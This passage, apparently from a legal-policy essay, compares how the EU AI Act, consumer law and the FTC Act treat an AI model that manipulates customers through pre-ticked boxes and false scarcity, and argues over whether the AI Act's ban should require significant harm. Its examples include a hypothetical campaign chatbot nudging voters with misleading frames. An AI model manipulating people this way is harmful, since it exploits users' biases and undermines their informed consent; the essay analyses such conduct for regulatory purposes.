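| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Doesn't apply to the company's own shop | Doesn't apply | – |
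| FTC Act, deception | Illegal | Legal unless the page misleads | What a reasonable customer would understand |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Probably illegal | Uncertain | That customers couldn't reasonably avoid the loss |
| US subscription law | May undermine consent | Possibly illegal | That she didn't give informed consent |

The AI Act is therefore one of the least useful laws here, even though it is the only one in the table written for AI. It would matter more if the assistant sold people worthless investments and they lost their savings.

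### Whether the harm should have to be significant

The case for requiring significant harm is that a ban on manipulation would otherwise cover too much. Every menu has a first item and every advertisement frames its product in some way, and both can exploit a bias. If each of these could lead to a fine of 7% of turnover, companies might avoid useful recommendations as well as harmful ones. Regulators would also have to decide which appeals bypass a person's reason, a question on which philosophers still disagree. The requirement limits the ban to cases where the harm is serious enough that answering this question matters less.

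However, the ban misses small losses spread over many people, which are the losses a large company is most likely to cause when it profits from biases. None of the 60,000 phone customers loses enough to sue or perhaps even to notice. Yet together they lose far more than a few people who lose their savings to a fraudulent chatbot, a case the ban does cover.

Consumer law fills part of this gap because, as the European Commission notes, it has no such threshold. It covers false scarcity and may cover the ticked box, but it doesn't apply outside commerce. If a campaign's chatbot used a misleading frame to move many voters by a few points, the consumer directive wouldn't apply because nobody was selling anything, and it would be hard to show significant harm to any one voter. The Commission accepts that broader harm to society can add to individual harm, but it is unclear how much that would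 count.

The FTC's unfairness test could be a compromise for commerce. Under this test, small losses can be added together, but most advertising is still allowed because the injury must also be hard to avoid and greater than any benefits. The EU could count total harm in the same way. But the American test has its own weakness when companies exploit biases, because a consumer who accepts a default could always have chosen something else. To protect that consumer, a court would have to consider how people actually respond to a pre-ticked box, which experiments on defaults could help show.
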